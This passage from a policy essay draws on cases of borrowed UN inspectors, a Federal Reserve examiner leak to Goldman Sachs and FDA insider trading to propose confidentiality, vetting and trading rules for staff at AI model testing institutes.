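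A testing institute could find itself in Gruemm's position. If a former tester claimed publicly that a model was dangerous and that the institute had missed it, the institute's best evidence against the claim might be confidential information from a developer.

### Inspectors on loan

The United Nations learned about the risks of borrowed staff in the 1990s. UNSCOM, the commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons after the Gulf War, paid only its support staff. Governments supplied and paid its professional staff, according to a United Nations oral history interview. The press later reported that the United States had used the commission to spy on Iraq's security and military services.

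By 1999 Iraq was blocking all international inspections. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that a UN panel then recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan. UN employees staffed UNMOVIC, the inspection commission's successor, according to its *Basic facts*.

Iraq had its own reasons to keep inspectors out, but the spying reports gave it a good argument for doing so and harmed inspectors who had done nothing wrong. Similarly, if a developer's secondee took a rival's secrets back from a testing institute, the rival would have reason to distrust everyone who worked there.

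### The bank examiner who joined Goldman Sachs

Bank examiners read a bank's internal records and write confidential judgements of its management and risks. They must protect "confidential supervisory information", which, under the federal rule quoted in a New York Fed court filing, includes anything derived from or related to an examination report. This covers an examiner's own memo, even if the bank never saw it.

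The main checks on bank examiners concern money. Federal Reserve staff generally can't own bank shares, and the law restricts examiners from borrowing from banks they examine. Under a 2004 law, anyone who was a senior examiner of a bank for at least two of their last 12 months in the job can't take paid work from that bank or its parent company, including as a consultant, for a year after leaving. Anyone who breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $250,000, a ban from the industry for up to five years, or both.

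Rohit Bansal spent seven years as an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and joined Goldman Sachs in July 2014, according to CFO. Goldman assigned him to advise a bank he had supervised, although the New York Fed had told him not to work with that bank until early 2015. A friend still at the Fed, Jason Gross, then gave him about 35 confidential documents on about 20 occasions, according to BloombergQuint's *Former Goldman Sachs Banker Barred From Industry Over Fed Leak*.

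Bansal shared the material with colleagues working for the same client. When Goldman's management found out, it dismissed Bansal and his boss, and the Fed dismissed Gross, according to American Banker's *Goldman Agrees to Pay $50M to Settle N.Y. Fed Leak Case*.

| Who | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Rohit Bansal | Misdemeanour conviction, two years' probation, $5,000 fine, permanent ban from banking |
| Jason Gross | Misdemeanour conviction, ban from the affairs of insured banks |
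| Joseph Jiampietro, a Goldman managing director | Permanent ban from banking |
| Goldman Sachs | $50 million to New York's regulator, three years without access to certain regulatory information |

The Federal Reserve Board (2015) banned Bansal from banking, and Gross accepted a ban in a plea agreement, as BankersOnline's *Banker banned from industry* notes. Goldman admitted that it had failed to supervise Bansal.

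The case against Jiampietro took much longer. The Fed began proceedings in 2016, accusing him of asking Bansal to obtain secrets from his old employer. It also alleged that he had hired Bansal for that purpose, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. Jiampietro eventually agreed to the ban, Reuters reported, so the hiring allegation was never fully tested.

The criminal penalties were light, and neither man at the centre of the leak went to prison. The professional bans probably hurt more, because they shut both men out of the careers that had made the information worth stealing. Goldman's $50 million payment matters most for AI testing. A company that hires a former official can see what that person is working on more easily than the official's old department can, and the risk of such a large payment gives the company a reason to check.

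The leak also depended on Gross, who still worked for the bank supervisor and copied documents for his friend Bansal. A limit on Bansal's next job could not stop Gross from doing that.

### The chemist who traded on drug approvals

FDA staff learn before investors do whether a drug company's product is heading for approval. Cheng Yi Liang had been an FDA chemist since 1996 and could open the agency's password-protected system for tracking applications, according to the Justice Department. Between July 2006 and March 2011 he used what he found there to trade in more than two dozen companies, according to BioSpace's *Former FDA Chemist Gets 5 Years for Insider Trading*. He gained just over $3.77 million, including losses avoided.

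Liang pleaded guilty to securities fraud and to making false statements for leaving the profits off his FDA financial disclosure forms (Justice Department, 2012). In March 2012, a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, followed by three years of supervised release, and he had to forfeit $3.7 million.

FDA staff who must file financial disclosures can't own shares in companies the agency significantly regulates, including drug makers, and neither can their spouses or minor children. Other staff may keep small holdings. Liang filed disclosures, so the ban presumably already applied to him. But he traded through accounts in relatives' names, according to the National Consumers League's *FDA insider sentenced for stock trades*, and for nearly five years his disclosures included only what he chose to report.

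Another FDA case resembles the one at Goldman. Gordon Johnston, once deputy director of the agency's generic drugs office, joined a trade association and secretly worked for a hedge fund. The Securities and Exchange Commission said that Johnston had "tricked" a former colleague into sharing information about a generic drug, according to The Pink Sheet's *Insider Trading Bull's-Eye*. The colleague may not have found the conversation odd. The FDA has no general waiting period before departing officials can work for the industry, so such contacts are common and mostly innocent.

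### What developers ask of their own staff

AI developers face the same risk from their own engineers, as Linwei Ding's theft from Google showed. The best-known guide to the problem is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024. It sets out five security levels for a model's weights, each defined by the kind of attack it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
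|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Most operations by capable states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

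RAND advised developers to keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people reach them and set up programmes to detect insider threats. It thought no company could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so would take government help.

Developers adopted parts of this. In February 2025, Google DeepMind used RAND's security levels in its safety framework and recommended SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. In May 2025, Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls for its most capable model, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. But its standard for that model did not aim to stop a sophisticated insider, such as an engineer with regular access to those systems. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited discussion of some projects to staff already admitted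 to them and added fingerprint scans at some doors.

These accounts describe technical controls in much more detail than background checks. A company can pay a commercial firm to look for convictions and false CVs, but it can't search intelligence files. In the United States, a company can sponsor clearances only for classified government work. A tester with a Top Secret clearance has therefore probably been vetted more thoroughly than most of the engineers who built the model.

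RAND's security levels are for protecting model weights, which testers don't normally hold, so an institute can't simply adopt one as its target. But the advice to limit the number of copies and the number of people with access applies just as well to jailbreaks and safeguard designs. An institute could also easily adopt two-person approval, so that a tester who wanted to export a developer's full safeguard design would need a colleague to agree.

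### Rules the testing institutes could borrow

A developer whose cooperation is voluntary can already refuse a particular tester quietly and for any reason. A written objection procedure would make refusals visible. The institute could send the developer each tester's name and employers from the past few years, and give it five working days to object. The IAEA's 30-day objection period would use up the whole review window under Executive Order 14409.

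Iran's objections to inspectors show how a developer could misuse a right to reject testers. The developer might prefer to exclude the people who are best at breaking safeguards, and it could describe almost any of them as a security concern. The institute should therefore accept an objection only for a stated reason, such as a recent job with a rival or a past breach of confidence, and publish how many objections each developer makes. It should also agree beforehand what happens if a developer makes too many, since the IAEA's board had the power to act on Iran's objections in 2023 and didn't.

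Under this procedure, a developer could also use a list of the government's best testers to recruit them, a drawback the IAEA hardly faces. The agreement should forbid this use of the list.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which governs another international inspectorate, requires every post to have a formal description stating what confidential information its holder needs, if any. Adopting the same rule would cost an AI institute almost nothing. A manager who had to write that a post needs access to "unrepaired weaknesses in three developers' safeguards" would find it harder to justify asking for only the basic check.

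Developers could keep their most sensitive designs in their own offices and let testers read them there, as countries can with nuclear designs. That would prevent a mistake like the one at Fordow, but the developer could see which pages the testers read. This arrangement is more suitable for descriptions of how a safeguard works than for the tests themselves.

Staff with access to unpublished results should not own or trade shares in AI developers, companies with large stakes in them, or the main chip suppliers. The ban should also apply to spouses and minor children, but exempt broad investment funds. It should cover prediction markets too, where people bet on which company will have the best model by a certain date. Insider dealing in listed shares is already a crime, but a ban is much easier to enforce because the institute only has to show that the tester held the shares.

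Liang's case shows the risk of relying on a form. Many investment banks have their employees' brokers send account statements directly to the bank, and an institute could do the same. That still wouldn't reveal an account in a cousin's name. To detect trading through such an account, the institute would need to log who opened each result and give the log to financial regulators when a share price moved suspiciously. Recruits who already own shares they can't sell quickly could use a pricing arrangement like the one Ian Hogarth accepted.

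**Penalties for the new employer.** The UK institute is not a regulator and couldn't fine a company as New York fined Goldman, but it could withhold help that developers want. Each testing agreement could include a promise not to seek or use a former tester's knowledge of rivals, and to report any the company comes across. A company that broke the promise could lose the institute's technical help and its warnings about new attacks for a fixed period. Each developer would give up a small advantage in exchange for protection against all the others.

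When a tester leaves for a developer, the institute should tell the remaining staff what they can no longer discuss with that person. This might not have stopped Gross, who evidently knew he was breaking the rules, but the colleague Johnston approached might have asked whether the conversation was allowed.

An institute should also copy the broad definition of supervisory information. A rule that protects everything derived from a test would cover a tester's notes on which attacks failed. It would also cover a jailbreak the tester invents, which might not otherwise count as the developer's secret because the developer didn't write it.

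### Where the comparison fails

The American restriction on senior bank examiners would not transfer well to AI testers. It bars examiners from working for a bank they examined, which makes sense if the danger is that they go easy on a future employer. But a tester does more harm by joining a rival of the developer they tested. The United States also has thousands of banks, so an examiner barred from one can work at many others. If testers could not join any developer they had tested, or any rival of one, they would have almost nowhere in the industry to work.

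Banks and drug companies can't opt out of supervision. A bank has to keep handing over its records after a leak, and a drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States without the FDA's approval. Their regulators can therefore keep working after a scandal that might end a voluntary testing programme. This is a reason for the AI institutes to be stricter than the older bodies.

The secrets also differ in how long they matter and whom they can harm. Advance knowledge of a drug approval is very valuable until the announcement and almost worthless afterwards, and its misuse mostly harms other investors. A universal jailbreak for a model that can help with a biological weapon could lead to injuries among people with no connection to the company, for as long as the weakness remains.

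The bankers who copied documents and the chemist who traded shares left records that investigators could follow, but a tester who joins a rival and remembers which attacks worked leaves no such record. The older bodies have had little success against that kind of loss, or at least none that anyone could measure, so their rules are a better guide to protecting files and share prices than know-how.
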